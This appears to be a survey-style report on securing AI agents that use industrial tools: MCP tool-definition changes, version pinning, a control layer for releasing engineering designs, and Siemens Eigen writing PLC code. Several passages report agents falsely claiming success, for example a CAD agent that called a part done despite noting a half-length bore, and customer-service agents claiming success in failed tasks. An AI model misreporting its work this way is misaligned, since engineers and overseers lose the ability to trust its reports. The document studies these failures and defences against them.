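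*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a security layer around the existing MCP messages. It adds agent identities, signatures on messages and tool definitions, and protection against replayed messages. In the March version, the tool signature covers the full tool object, which avoids the gap left by hashing only the description. MCPS is an individual's Internet-Draft, so MCP servers don't have to support it.

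A company can also keep its own registry of approved servers. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a working system in which a server publishes a signed statement of its identity and the sensitivity of the data it may handle. The host checks the statement before the first call, and a separate list names the tools the agent may use on that server. If an agent connected to an email service requests an unlisted tool that deletes every message, the host refuses before anything reaches the network.

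This limits the damage when a server adds a dangerous new tool, because the tool isn't on the list. But "set_pressure" is on the list and stays there when its unit changes. Metere treats later schema changes as a separate problem and states explicitly that the system doesn't stop an approved server from misbehaving within its permitted tools.

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and registers users, agents, tools and data services in one identity system. Both sides of a connection prove their identity, a policy limits each operation, and a log records it. After an accident, the log would help an investigator establish which server received the value 250, but it would show that the server interpreted the value as bar only if the server also logged the unit it used.

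The history of npm and PyPI, two large directories of software packages, gives some reason to expect MCP's supporters to adopt stronger checks. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali et al., 2025) compares MCP with these directories, which began with few controls and adopted stronger signing and publisher checks after attackers uploaded malicious packages. Protection for MCP is still uneven. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula et al., 2026) maps published defences onto six layers of an MCP system and finds that most protect individual tools, with persistent gaps in the host application, the network connection and the supply chain. The mapping does not measure how well these defences work.

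### The cost of asking again

All these checks need a rule for when a detected change requires a person to approve the tool again. Requiring approval every time is the safest rule in theory, but people who see too many requests tend to approve them without reading.

Ameur and colleagues replayed 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They counted how often each rule would have triggered a request about a tool that the user had already approved.

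| The client asks again after | Requests | What it accepts without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 | Changed code behind the same definition |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 | The above, and edited descriptions |
| A schema change that allows new input (SchemaCaps) | 645 | The above, and schemas that only become stricter |
| A schema change that makes old calls invalid | 617 | Changed code, edited descriptions, and 412 changes that allow new input |

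An update can give the agent more power even if every old call still works. The last rule misses this because it follows the ordinary software idea of compatibility, under which such an update is harmless. In one release of the Desktop Commander server, for example, the tool "execute_command" gained an optional argument for choosing the command interpreter. In a plant, a similar optional argument might let the agent skip the slow pressure ramp, a choice it didn't have when someone approved the tool.

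SchemaCaps requests approval for such changes but not for changes that only make a schema stricter. It makes only 28 more requests than the compatibility rule, partly because it ignores descriptions. That makes it a poor choice on its own for the pressure tool, whose unit is stated in the description. If an update openly replaced "kilopascals" with "bar", SchemaCaps would accept it without requesting approval.

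A plant should probably hash the whole definition and accept the extra requests, at least for tools that write to machines. A plant with a few stable tools would likely see far fewer than 2,004 requests. Only 109 of those came from the official reference servers, and the rest came from 15 popular third-party servers that changed often.

An engineer has a good chance of spotting the problem if the approval screen shows the old and new descriptions side by side, with "kilopascals" and "bar" highlighted. A message that the hash doesn't match gives the engineer little to judge. Kraishan recommends that the registry publish the differences between old and new descriptions in a form that software can read.

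The automated check usually adds little delay. SchemaCaps' test proxy, a program that sits between client and server, added about half a millisecond to each call. Deciding whether to accept a changed tool usually took 22 milliseconds, but the slowest case took 10.5 seconds. The proxy holds calls while it decides, which could matter if a waiting call is meant to lower the pressure.

Human review causes a much longer delay. Under the strictest rule, a typo corrected at night could suspend the pressure tool until an engineer arrives in the morning. If the plant runs the server itself, it can keep the old version working until then. Operators should also have a way to lower the pressure without the agent.

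### Pinning the code and testing what it does

To prevent a hidden change in the code, a company has to run an approved copy of the server and everything it depends on. The simplest method is to package them together, hash the package, and run it only if the hash matches the approved one. The drawing or controller program that a tool edits has its own versions, which the hash doesn't cover.

Pinning a tool preserves its behaviour but doesn't prove that the behaviour was right when the company approved it. If the tool already used the wrong unit, it will repeat the error after every restart. The company therefore has to test the tool before approving it, and again before accepting an update.

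ProbeID automates part of this. When someone approves a tool, the system records the tool's responses to a set of valid test calls. Later it repeats a secret selection of those calls and refuses the tool if the responses differ too much. In an experiment with an agent, this reduced the number of tasks corrupted by a swapped tool from 15 of 16 to 9, without reducing task success. Some swapped tools passed every time because they differed from the originals only on inputs that the recorded tests didn't include.

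Testing responses has a further weakness when the tool controls a machine. The pressure server may answer "target set to 250" both before and after the update, even if the command's effect has changed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect effects that never appear in a response. To detect them, an engineer would have to compare the command with the reading from a separate pressure gauge or a simulated vessel. The live vessel is also the wrong place for dozens of test calls, and even on a test rig the first value should be tiny, because a unit error would multiply it by a hundred.

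The table compares the defences against an update that changes the unit in the server's code. The supplier may announce the change in the tool's description, signal it by renaming the argument, or not announce it.

| Defence | New description | Renamed argument | No announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version number | Only if the supplier raises it | Only if the supplier raises it | Only if the supplier raises it |
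| Hash of the description | Detects | Misses | Misses |
| Hash of the input schema | Misses | Detects | Misses |
| Hash of the whole definition | Detects | Detects | Misses |
| Signature | Misses if the supplier signed it | Misses if the supplier signed it | Misses |
| List of approved servers and tool names | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Pinned server software | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents |
| Test with a separate pressure gauge | Detects | Detects | Detects |

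An announced change can still cause an accident. A model that reads the new description will probably send 2.5, but a saved script or a client with an old copy of the tool list will keep sending 250.

### Does pinning delay security fixes?

Pinning also keeps old flaws in place. If version 1.4 of the pressure server lets anyone on the network call it without a password and version 1.5 fixes this, a plant that pins 1.4 stays exposed until someone approves the update. Hou and colleagues list both malicious updates and unpatched old versions among MCP's risks, and guarding against one can easily increase the other.

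Some evidence supports updating quickly. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that 6.8% of the scanned servers have unauthenticated network exposure, a flaw that an update could fix. The same scan found no obvious hidden instructions. But scanning current code for known patterns can't show how often updates break or sabotage a tool, so the scan doesn't settle which risk is larger.

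Staged updates make the choice less stark. The company installs version 1.5 on a test rig and runs its regression tests, a saved set of calls with known correct results. If they pass, it updates one less critical machine, watches it for a while, and then updates the others. A single small command and a gauge reading are enough to catch the unit error, so a test that takes minutes could prevent the accident. Subtler changes, such as a different response when a sensor fails, need more tests and may still go undetected.

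Some fixes can't wait for all the stages. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the plant can block every connection to the server except the agent's while it tests the update. Suppliers can release the security fix separately from new features so that the engineer has less to check. A pin should also have a deadline for reviewing each fix, because otherwise a temporary delay can easily last until the next planned outage.

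For tools that write to machines, pinning with staged updates seems clearly better than automatic updates. A flawed server can often be shielded for a few days, but a wrong unit in an updated definition takes effect on the first call. The case for pinning is weaker for a tool that only fetches manuals, because a bad update would do less damage and automatic fixes save work.

A plant can't pin the version of a server that the supplier runs, because the supplier can replace the code at any time. The plant can hash the tool definition and repeat its tests, but a code change that leaves the definition the same may affect the vessel before the next test. For a tool that sets pressure, that's a good reason to run the server inside the plant.

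## A cooling-plate redesign: when a successful call is not a correct change

Pinning a tool keeps its behaviour stable, but an agent can still use the right tool on the wrong drawing, or change the drawing correctly and then simulate an older version. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology, proposes a control layer between an agent and its engineering tools to catch such errors. The framework covers work inside a single company, which controls the accounts, the design data and the release of new versions. The group has built prototypes of some parts, but others are only designs.

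### The task and its test values

The running example is a battery cold plate, which carries heat away with coolant that flows through internal channels. An agent has to bring the plate's highest temperature down to 40 °C while limiting the pressure drop, the pressure the coolant loses on its way through. It must not change the ports' roles or move the mounting points.

| | Original design | Candidate | Limit |
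|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 8, each 1.5 mm wide | 12, each 1.6 mm wide | |
| Highest temperature at 8 litres per minute | 43.20 °C | 39.44 °C | 40 °C |
| Pressure drop at 8 litres per minute | 98.15 kPa | 40.44 kPa | 45 kPa |
| Highest temperature at 9 litres per minute | Not given | 39.04 °C | 40 °C |
| Pressure drop at 9 litres per minute | Not given | 50.07 kPa | 60 kPa |

These results come from a simplified model that the group used to build test cases, and its physics has not been validated. When the group later simulated the original plate in OpenFOAM, an open-source fluid solver, the pressure drop at the same flow was 17.56 kPa instead of 98.15 kPa. The two calculations use different calibrations, and neither predicts how a real plate would perform.

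The agent plans to change the geometry in computer-aided design (CAD) software and identify the inlet and outlet in the new model. It then has to build a new mesh, the grid of small cells on which the solver calculates, and simulate both flow rates. Finally, it requests that the candidate be released as the new baseline.

*Configuration Baselines*, by Metcalf, Hallenbeck and colleagues, describes a baseline as a consistent, unchangeable set of information that can include models, databases and files. The cold plate's current baseline includes the geometry, its mesh, the solver inputs for both flow rates, and the conclusions about temperature and pressure. Replacing only the geometry would leave the other items describing the old plate.

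### Eight ways to get it wrong

Each step of the plan can report success and still go wrong. Before the agent starts, it may rely on an expired record showing that its solver is suitable for the job. It may also plan to check only the temperature and not the pressure drop.

After changing the geometry, the agent may simulate the old mesh and get an error-free report about the old plate. It may send a width in millimetres to a tool that expects metres. The CAD program may also save the file without an error even though the channels are still 1.5 mm wide.

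The remaining failures concern what happens to the results. Two reports may agree only because both rely on the same faulty mesh, in which case the second adds no independent support. A colleague may release another change while the simulation runs, leaving the agent's candidate based on an outdated baseline. After an interruption, the agent may resume from a checkpoint that still contains the old geometry.

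A sandbox like OpenShell would let these errors through, as it would the wrong pump housing.

Errors like the unchanged width are common enough to matter. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) gave 13 design tasks to models from four vendors and measured the resulting parts with a CAD geometry engine. Agents that wrote each design in a single attempt claimed to have finished in 153 of 156 attempts. In 22 of the 156 (14.1%), the agent claimed success for a valid solid that broke at least one requirement.

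When the agents had to see measurements of their final part before claiming success, this number fell to 5. In one of the five, a bushing's 20 mm bore stopped halfway through. The agent noted in its final message that the bore was half the required length, but still reported the part as done.

The test is too small to estimate a rate for engineering work in general. One bracket task with an ambiguous description inflated the error counts, but the rate still fell from 11.1% to 1.4% when that task is excluded. The improvement seems to come from the rule about when an agent may claim success. In a rerun, agents got the same measurements but could submit a last revision without seeing it measured. They made 14 such errors instead of 5, a difference that is statistically marginal on its own.

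Agents also claim false successes outside engineering. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found that customer-service agents claimed success in nearly half of the airline and retail tasks they failed. Language models that judged the transcripts often missed these false claims because of the agent's confident closing message. Measuring the part is therefore a better check than asking another model whether the job looks finished.

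### Six questions that need separate answers

| Question | A correct "yes" for the cold plate | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: who is calling? | The design agent used its own account | It may have no permission to change this plate |
| Authority: may it do this now? | It has permission to edit this geometry | It may send the wrong unit |
| Tool success: did the call finish? | The CAD program saved the file | The channels may still be 1.5 mm wide |
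| Actual effect: what changed? | The file contains twelve 1.6 mm channels | The plate may still run too hot |
| Evidence: what do the results support? | Both simulations used the new mesh and met the limits | The baseline may have moved |
| Release: may it become official? | The candidate matches the current baseline and conditions | A later change may make the evidence outdated |

A company can't replace these answers with a single "approved" label, because they depend on different information and become available at different times. The login system doesn't store channel widths, and the CAD file doesn't record what a colleague released this morning. One answer can also change from yes to no while the others stay the same, for example when the agent's permission expires during a valid simulation.

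Wang and colleagues treat identity and authority as one area of control. They add areas for the plan, the combined effect of several steps, and recovery and later changes, bringing the total to eight. The combined effect matters because each step can be acceptable on its own even when the order is wrong, such as when an agent runs the simulation before changing the geometry.

### Permission for one task

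The control layer gives the agent a short-lived permission, which the group calls a lease, for its current task. The lease specifies the agent, the task, the object, the allowed operations and an expiry time. For example, a lease might let the agent edit the cold plate's geometry for an hour, but not edit the battery case or release anything. The lease ends early if the task changes, someone withdraws the approval, or a person takes over.

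One agent can't pass its permission to another. If a design agent hands the new geometry to a simulation agent, the simulation agent must confirm that it received the right version and get its own permission to run the solver. The group tested these handoffs only in three scripted cases, not with several language models working together.

*CreepScope* (2026) compares access that lasts for a whole task with even narrower access that expires after each step. The step-by-step version relies on an evaluator that already knows what each step needs, so its result is an upper limit on what a real system could achieve.

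A long simulation may still be running when its short-lived permission expires. Killing the job could destroy hours of useful work, so the framework can let it finish but keeps the result isolated until a person or program has checked it against the current versions and rules.

### Tying each call to exact versions

The control layer records which versions of the object, the baseline, the rules and the tools a decision applies to. It then freezes this record, and a later change to any of these items requires a new record. A file name alone can't identify the object, because last week's version of the drawing may have the same name.

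The names of features inside a model are unreliable too. Adding four channels changes the faces of the CAD model, so a saved reference to the inlet may point to the wrong face. The layer has to find exactly one face that meets all the conditions for the inlet, such as its connection to the coolant and its direction. If two faces qualify, the layer leaves the inlet unresolved, even if one has the right name.

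Just before a call, the layer looks up the actual input files again so that nobody can swap one after the approval. It compares the target's current version with the recorded version before it checks the permission, so an agent with a valid permission can't overwrite a drawing that someone has since revised. The layer then looks for duplicate requests so that a retry after a network failure doesn't start the same simulation twice.

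### Comparing the object before and after

After the call, the layer reads the saved file and compares it with the earlier one. The task specifies which changes must happen, which may happen and which must not. For the cold plate, the channels must become 1.6 mm wide and the mounting points must not move. A file with 1.5 mm channels fails this comparison even if the CAD program reported success.

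Other researchers had already built parts of this. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool conditions that must hold before and after a call. *ReliCAD* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) turns a user's request into a structured specification and feeds the results of checks back into the design work. It achieved a validity rate of 99.8% but scored only 0.8753 for overlap with the reference shapes (1 is a perfect match), so a valid shape can evidently still differ from the intended one.

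Even if the new shape is perfect, the later simulation may not have used it. Wang and colleagues therefore require a record of the geometry each mesh came from, and of the mesh and operating conditions used for each simulation result. The layer can then reject a report about the old plate before anyone uses it as evidence for the new one.

### Checking the baseline again before release

Suppose a colleague releases a change to the mounting points while the agent's simulation is running. The agent's results were correct for the baseline it started from, but may not hold for the new one.

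Just before release, the layer compares the current baseline, the candidate's content and the acceptance conditions with the versions it evaluated. If any of them differs, the candidate goes back for evaluation against the current versions. The comparison and the release must be one indivisible database operation so that the baseline can't change between them. The prototype handled all 400 runs correctly, sending the candidate back in the 200 where the baseline changed first and releasing it in the 200 where the release came first. A live machine is harder to protect this way because its physical state has no versions to compare.

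Approvals can also change during the work. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, describes a case in which someone withdraws the only approval for a software release while the software stays the same. A version check still passes, so the release goes out without approval. In tests with coding agents, a service that checked only versions carried out all twelve releases whose approval had just ended, while one that also rechecked the approval at the moment of release carried out none.

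Checking the version and the approval separately can also fail. Suppose an engineer approves the cold plate at version 7, approves it again at version 8, and then withdraws the second approval. A check for any live approval passes because the version 7 approval still stands. A separate check for any approval naming the current version passes because it counts the withdrawn one, so the change clears both checks although no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro avoids this by requiring a single approval to meet every condition.

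### Reject, hold or permit

The framework uses the same rule for every decision. Let V be the set of confirmed violations and U the set of required facts that are still unknown.

- If V contains anything, the layer rejects the change.
- If V is empty but U is not, it holds the change.
- If both are empty, it permits the change.

A pressure drop of 50 kPa at 8 litres per minute exceeds the 45 kPa limit, so the layer rejects the plate even if the temperature is very good or missing. If the pressure drop is acceptable but the temperature is missing, the layer holds the plate until someone supplies the temperature.

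The last line of the rule also requires the layer to have established which checks apply and completed them, because an unexamined plate has no known violations or listed unknowns either.

Holding a design whenever a required fact is missing also delays acceptable designs. In one test, the group took acceptable designs and randomly removed each of four required facts, such as the mesh's fingerprint and the current baseline, 20% of the time. At least one fact should then be missing in about 59% of runs (1 − 0.8⁴). The prototype held 55.5% of the designs and released them once the facts came back. When the group made the software treat unknown facts as passes, it let through 48 of 200 hazardous cases in the same test. The delays seem worth accepting for a design release, which can usually wait, unlike many commands to a running plant.

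### No hazardous releases in 29 cases

To test the rules, the group wrote 29 cases in which the agent's change should not become official, three or four for each of the eight areas. It ran every case once in each of four setups, using the simplified physics model.

| Setup | Hazardous changes released |
|---|---|
| Trusts tool reports | 29 of 29 |
| Adds object versions and protection against duplicate requests | 26 of 29 |
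| Also isolates candidates and expired results, and checks the baseline before release | 22 of 29 |
| Adds the engineering rules | 0 of 29 |

With the engineering rules, the prototype rejected 22 cases for confirmed violations, held four because facts were missing and sent three back because a reference had changed. It also accepted all six acceptable designs in a companion test. The companion test matters because a system that blocked everything would also have accepted none of the 29 cases.

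Wang and colleagues state that their result of 0 of 29 measures conformity to a closed set of cases, not the probability of safety. The rules and the cases share the same assumptions about what can go wrong, so the test can't show how the software would handle an error that nobody foresaw. The weaker setups lack the engineering checks by design and are not copies of commercial products. Still, version and baseline checks without engineering rules stopped only 7 of the 29 cases, which illustrates how many errors can pass through a process with good version control.

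The group then removed one mechanism at a time to see which cases depended on it. Without the checks on plans and combined steps, all six related cases got through. Without the before-and-after comparison, all four of its cases got through. Three of four got through without the last baseline check, and two of four without tracking dependent files. Only one of four got through without the check for shared sources, because other rules caught the rest.

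A separate test used a language model to propose the actions, with scripted tools in place of real ones. The engineering rules blocked all 64 of the model's unsafe requests. The setup with only version and baseline checks let 16 of 28 unsafe requests through. The model finished 54 of 72 tasks with the engineering rules and 52 without them, so the stricter control didn't reduce the number of finished tasks in this test. With the rules, the other 18 tasks went to a person after six turns.

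### Complete evidence, failing plate

The OpenFOAM runs test two distinctions with a real solver. In one run, the group cut the coolant flow through the original plate from 8 litres per minute to 1 to simulate a degraded pump. The highest temperature reached 74.85 °C, above the 40 °C limit, while the pressure drop was only 0.49 kPa.

The evidence was complete, because the records contained everything needed to answer the question, but the plate failed the engineering assessment. A system with a single field for "verification complete" could easily pass this plate on as verified. The case demonstrates only the software's logic, because the group used a model for turbulent flow even though the coolant moves smoothly at such a low flow rate.

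In another run, the solver took about 91 seconds, but the permission lasted only 60. The results met the temperature and pressure limits, and the two simpler setups used them directly. The two stricter setups isolated the results and read the current baseline again. They accepted the results without repeating the simulation if the baseline hadn't changed, and required a new evaluation otherwise. The group chose the 60-second limit so that the permission would expire before the solver finished, so the test doesn't show how long a real permission should last.

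### Wrong parts that passed the checks

The prototypes also released some wrong parts, and these errors are probably more useful to other developers than the perfect score.

The most extensive case involved mounting brackets. A language model worked with real CAD and meshing tools, and 49 of its designs entered a test baseline. Eighteen were brackets, and the CAD tool recorded the mounting interface as not preserved in all 18. The adapter, the code that passes the tool's output to the rules, always reported a match, so the rules never received the warning. In one bracket, the centre of a hole was 120.5 mm along a plate only about 120 mm long.

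The group's separate audit script did not distinguish the distance a hole had moved from its distance to the plate's edge, and it passed 17 of the 18 brackets. After the group repaired the adapter, the rules rejected all 18 old records and accepted a correct bracket. The hole positions come from the CAD tool's own records, not from independent measurements of the finished files, so 18 of 49 isn't a reliable error rate.

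A cold-plate test revealed a different gap in the checks. The requirements called for twelve channels 1.6 mm wide, but the test supplied a plate with twelve channels 2.4 mm wide. The software checked the number of channels, the wall thickness and the number of mounting holes. Nobody had installed a check for channel width, so the software found no violation and released the plate to the test baseline. Adding the width check fixed this case.

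The same could happen with any requirement that has no check. The group therefore proposes a list that links each requirement to a check and to the facts that check needs. A requirement without a check would count as unknown and block the release. The prototype doesn't do this in general, and it still has no check for the diameter of the mounting holes.

Recovery after a failure produced its own errors. In one test, the agent had rebuilt a faulty bracket, but a hole with a radius of 3.2 mm was now centred 115 mm along the 120 mm plate. That left 120 − 115 − 3.2 = 1.8 mm of material at the edge, below the 4 mm minimum. The CAD record contained a warning, but the recovery software checked the wrong field and found nothing, so it allowed work to continue, though it didn't release the bracket.

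The answer key for this test was also wrong, because it listed the bracket as a valid repair. The software's error therefore counted as a correct answer. When the group fixed the error, the score fell from 25 to 24 out of 30.

In three tasks of an earlier recovery test, the software approved repairs that had changed only the plan. A script had replaced the planned hole positions with correct ones but left the bracket itself unchanged, with 2.8 mm of material at the edge. The group's later recovery software reads the facts from a register that the agent's request can't overwrite. In a comparison on three selected cases, the original version approved all three false recoveries and the new one rejected them.

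The repaired software can also lead an agent to a correct part. In a small trial with eight bracket tasks, the software first put one of the model's designs on hold because facts were missing, then rejected it for bad geometry. The model rebuilt the bracket, and the software accepted it. The model finished four tasks and ran out of turns on the others.

All these releases went to test services, and the group hasn't tried the framework with commercial product-data systems such as Teamcenter or Windchill. Some of those systems may not be able to compare versions and release a design in a single operation. The framework would then need to lock the design during the release or be able to report that the outcome is uncertain. The group hasn't published its code or data, so other researchers can't yet rerun the experiments.

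## Siemens Eigen: agents that write controller programs

Siemens's Eigen Engineering Agent writes and changes programs for PLCs. It works with TIA Portal, the software engineers use to program Siemens controllers, draw operator screens, and configure drives and networks. Siemens released the agent on 20 April after a pilot with more than 100 companies in 19 countries (Siemens, 2026). In November, Siemens added a separate edition for PCS 7, a control system for chemical and pharmaceutical plants, and reported that paid licences had more than tripled between July and October.

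Siemens claims that Eigen completes work two to five times faster than manual methods, with up to 50% greater engineering efficiency and up to 80% higher "solution quality". Siemens didn't explain in the launch announcement how it measured quality, and by June it had dropped the "up to" from the 80% figure. Siemens is more careful about the PCS 7 edition, with an initial estimate of 20% to 60% less time on selected tasks.

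### What Eigen reads and changes

Eigen is a cloud service that connects to TIA Portal on the engineer's computer, according to Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent*, an article on an automation website. Its predecessor, Engineering Copilot TIA, connected through Openness, Siemens' API for automating work in TIA Portal. Isoketo's slides *Engineering Copilot TIA* (2026) show the copilot's main parts: an orchestrator, several language models, a searchable store of information, and separate functions for code, screens and documentation.

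The connection gives Eigen access to the whole project, including the program blocks, data types, operator screens and the links between them. A new employee can ask Eigen for every block that controls Station 3, for example. Siemens says that in one pilot, at a company that builds car production lines, this cut the time new engineers needed to learn a project from weeks to days.

Eigen can also change nearly everything it reads. Siemens' product page, *Eigen Engineering Agent*, lists writing and adapting PLC code, changing the properties of many objects at once, scripting operator screens, and setting up networks. It also lists reading and writing the parameters of drives, the devices that control motors, and one screenshot shows the torque limits for a group of drives. A wrong torque limit can damage a machine even if the PLC program is correct.

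Since June, Eigen has also been able to read electrical design files and use them to add devices and tags (named signals) to the project. This saves retyping, but an error in the electrical drawing can spread to the control software before anyone has looked at it. Eigen can also now generate a complete project from a plain-language description of a machine.

### How Eigen checks its own work

Eigen splits a task into steps, carries them out, compares the result with the project's requirements, and tries again until the work is ready for an engineer to review. It also writes test routines and fixes compile errors, as Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work* describes. A compile error means TIA Portal can't translate the code into a form the controller can run.

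Code that compiles can still be wrong. To test Eigen, Antomatix planted this fault in a conveyor project:

```
Run := Start AND Stop;
```

The correct line has "AND NOT Stop". Both versions compile, but with the faulty one the conveyor runs only while someone presses both start and stop. Antomatix asked Eigen to find the cause without changing anything, but the article gives the result only in a video.

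Eigen's tests are weaker evidence that code is correct when Eigen also wrote the code, because an error in interpreting the request may affect both. According to Antomatix, Siemens warns that it can't guarantee the correctness of generated PLC code and that engineers must check it.

### Who loads the program, and under whose name

A changed project affects the machine only after someone loads it onto the controller, a step engineers call a download. Siemens states this most clearly for the PCS 7 edition, which works "separate from the running plant". Engineers use their usual testing and approval procedures to decide what moves to production.

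Neither the launch announcement nor the product page includes a similar promise for the TIA Portal edition, and neither lists downloading among Eigen's abilities. According to *Siemens Engineering Copilot for TIA Portal automates PLC code and HMI setup*, Eigen's predecessor, the copilot, could import and compile a block once the engineer had accepted it, and the user then ran it on the controller. A person probably still starts the download with Eigen, but a plant should confirm this with Siemens and test it on a spare controller.

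The product page doesn't specify which account Eigen uses. The best available evidence is again from the copilot, based on the summary of its manual in Antomatix's *Siemens engineering Copilot*. The copilot ran on the engineer's computer with administrator rights, and the engineer's Windows account had to belong to a group with access to Openness. If Eigen works the same way, the computer's records may not distinguish the agent's changes from the engineer's, and the agent would have far more access than it needs to edit one block. NVIDIA's OpenShell, by contrast, runs without administrator rights.

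Users of the copilot could export their chats, and a company could turn on chat logging if its procedures required it. Isoketo adds that Siemens did not keep customer input in the cloud. This helps confidentiality, but an investigator may find no copy there after an accident. A chat log is also a poor substitute for a list of changed objects, because one sentence from the engineer can change a hundred of them.

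Siemens wrote that users of the copilot's beta version could turn individual capabilities on or off. This is a useful safeguard because a company that wants help only with PLC code could turn off hardware and drive configuration, bringing the agent closer to least privilege.

Siemens is also developing agents whose work leads more directly to physical objects. In November, Siemens (2026) presented a workflow in which a user describes an object and a task, and an agent chooses a robotic gripper, adapts its design, simulates it and prepares it for 3D printing. The agent uses the design tools through MCP, so a company would need to monitor the tools' definitions for changes. Siemens is developing the production cell with two partners, EOS and AM Solutions, at its electronics factory in Erlangen.

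### Editing a valve program

Suppose a plant collects used cleaning liquid in a tank. A valve at the bottom drains the tank into the sewer, but only after the laboratory has confirmed that the liquid is no longer acidic. In version 12 of the PLC program, this line controls the valve:

```
DrainValve := DrainRequest AND LabRelease;
```

An engineer asks the agent to drain the tank automatically when it is more than 80% full, still only with the laboratory's release. The agent writes version 13:

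```
DrainValve := DrainRequest AND LabRelease OR Level > 80.0;
```

The controller evaluates AND before OR, so a high level now opens the valve without the laboratory's release. The correct line needs brackets:

```
DrainValve := (DrainRequest OR Level > 80.0) AND LabRelease;
```

An edit can also fail halfway, for example if the tool crashes after changing the valve line but before creating the "Level" variable. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, proposes treating every tool call like a database transaction, which either takes effect completely or leaves everything as it was. If S is the state of the agent's environment at time t, and Δ is the change made by the tool call, then:

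- S(t+1) = S(t) + Δ, if the call succeeds
- S(t+1) = S(t), if the call fails

Yan's prototype runs known read-only commands directly and blocks known destructive ones. Before running any other command, it copies the working folder. If the command ends with an error code, the prototype restores the copy. Otherwise, it deletes the copy.

Yan tested read-only commands, destructive commands, failing changes and valid changes 20 times each, and the prototype handled all 80 attempts correctly. The test suite contained only ten scenarios, so these attempts covered few different situations.

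Installing a software package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it. The extra 1.82 seconds are 39% of the original time, though Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%. Most of the delay came from copying a 250 MB folder, so a larger project would take longer unless the storage system could take snapshots faster. A few seconds hardly matter when an agent is editing a program that an engineer will review later.

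The bigger weakness is that the method counts a wrong edit as a success if the edit finishes normally, so it protects the project only from broken edits. Version 13 of the valve program compiles and produces no error code, so the prototype would keep the change and delete the copy. The method may also need adapting for TIA Portal, because restoring files on disk doesn't necessarily undo changes in a project that is open in memory.

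### What version control records and misses

Version control lets the engineer compare version 13 with version 12 before anything reaches the plant. Siemens (2021) listed a Version Control Interface among the functions of TIA Portal V17. According to Antomatix, the newer V21 can export blocks in the main PLC languages as text, which makes them easier to manage in Git, the version-control system most programmers use. Commercial products also offer version control for PLC programs, and Copia's *Siemens* describes one based on Git.

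For each saved version, a system like Git records the changed lines, the author, the time and a comment. Comparing versions 12 and 13 would highlight the valve line, and an engineer who knows the rule about AND and OR could spot the missing brackets.

Review is harder when the agent has changed many things at once. In Tech Briefs' *Agentic AI Moves from Hype to Reality in Automation Engineering*, a Siemens product manager compares Eigen to a junior programmer and gives the example of it renaming more than 100 devices to follow a new convention. If one version contained all those new names and the valve change, the reviewer could easily miss the brackets. It's safer to save the renaming and the logic change as separate versions.

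The version history contains only what someone has saved in it. Suppose the pump that removes the drained liquid breaks down one night while version 12 is running. A technician connects a laptop to the controller and adds a condition that keeps the valve shut during a pump fault. The controller now runs a program that isn't in the history, but everyone in the office still believes it's running version 12.

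The agent reads the office project, so it builds version 13 without the technician's condition. When the engineer loads version 13, the download removes that protection. Every step in the version history looks correct, and comparing versions 12 and 13 doesn't show the loss because neither version contained the condition.

When someone connects the project to the controller and compares the two, TIA Portal marks the objects that don't match, as Packt's *Uploading from a PLC* explains. The programmer can then upload the controller's version into the project, choosing what to do with each conflict where different blocks have the same name. The upload recovers the technician's code, but probably not the reason for it. The engineer should therefore make this comparison before the agent starts, and again just before loading.

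A controller also holds values that change as it runs, such as counters, recipe settings and the current step of a sequence. The program text doesn't include them. In V21, Openness can take a snapshot of the actual values in the controller's data blocks, so a plant can save them with the program. An old snapshot may still be wrong for the current batch.

### Testing the program against a simulated plant

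If the engineer lets Eigen write the tests for version 13, the tests may miss the fault. One obvious test sets the level to 85% and the laboratory's release to true, and checks that the valve opens. Both the faulty line and the correct one pass this test. The fault appears only if a test sets the level to 85% and the release to false, and an agent that overlooked this case in the program may overlook it in the test too.

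A more realistic method is to run the complete program against a model of the plant. In *Sandbox-Enabled Digital Twin for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Udeshi, Raz and colleagues (2026) do this without modifying the controller software. They run it in a virtual machine and redirect its inputs and outputs, so that it reads simulated sensors and controls simulated equipment.

The "digital twin" here is a digital model with no link to a real plant, so a bad program can't open a real valve.

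The loop has a simple form in the usual notation of control engineering. Let x be the state of the simulated plant, y the sensor readings, u the controller's command and d an outside disturbance. At each time step k:

- x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k)), which the simulator calculates
- u(k+1) = g(y(k+1), z(k)), which the controller program calculates

Here z stands for the values the controller remembers from earlier steps. The function f is only a model and may be wrong, but g is the actual program.

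In the demonstration, the program controlled one generator in a standard model of a power network with 14 connection points. It ran on OpenPLC, an open-source PLC runtime, inside an emulated Raspberry Pi. The simulator sent the program the generator's frequency and electrical power, and the program returned a command for mechanical power. Three seconds into the 60-second run, the simulator added a 20-megawatt load at the far edge of the network.

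The group recorded the generator's response, along with processor counters, requests to the operating system, disk use and network traffic inside the controller's virtual machine. The operating system requests followed the controller's regular cycle, and the program hardly used the disk. The processor counters showed occasional spikes, but these didn't coincide with events in the power network and probably came from the operating system.

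These recordings matter because harmful code can stay inactive until the plant reaches a particular state, such as a certain tank level, so testing with a few made-up inputs could miss it. Engineers can use a simulated plant to run the program through many states and check for both wrong commands and unusual activity inside the controller. But the group reports one demonstration and no detection rates, so it isn't clear how many harmful programs the method would catch.

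To test the valve program, an engineer would connect version 13 to a simulated tank, withhold the laboratory's release and let the level rise. When the level passes 80%, the simulated valve opens without the release, which makes the fault obvious. The group's system can run such scenarios automatically, so the plant could repeat them for every new version.

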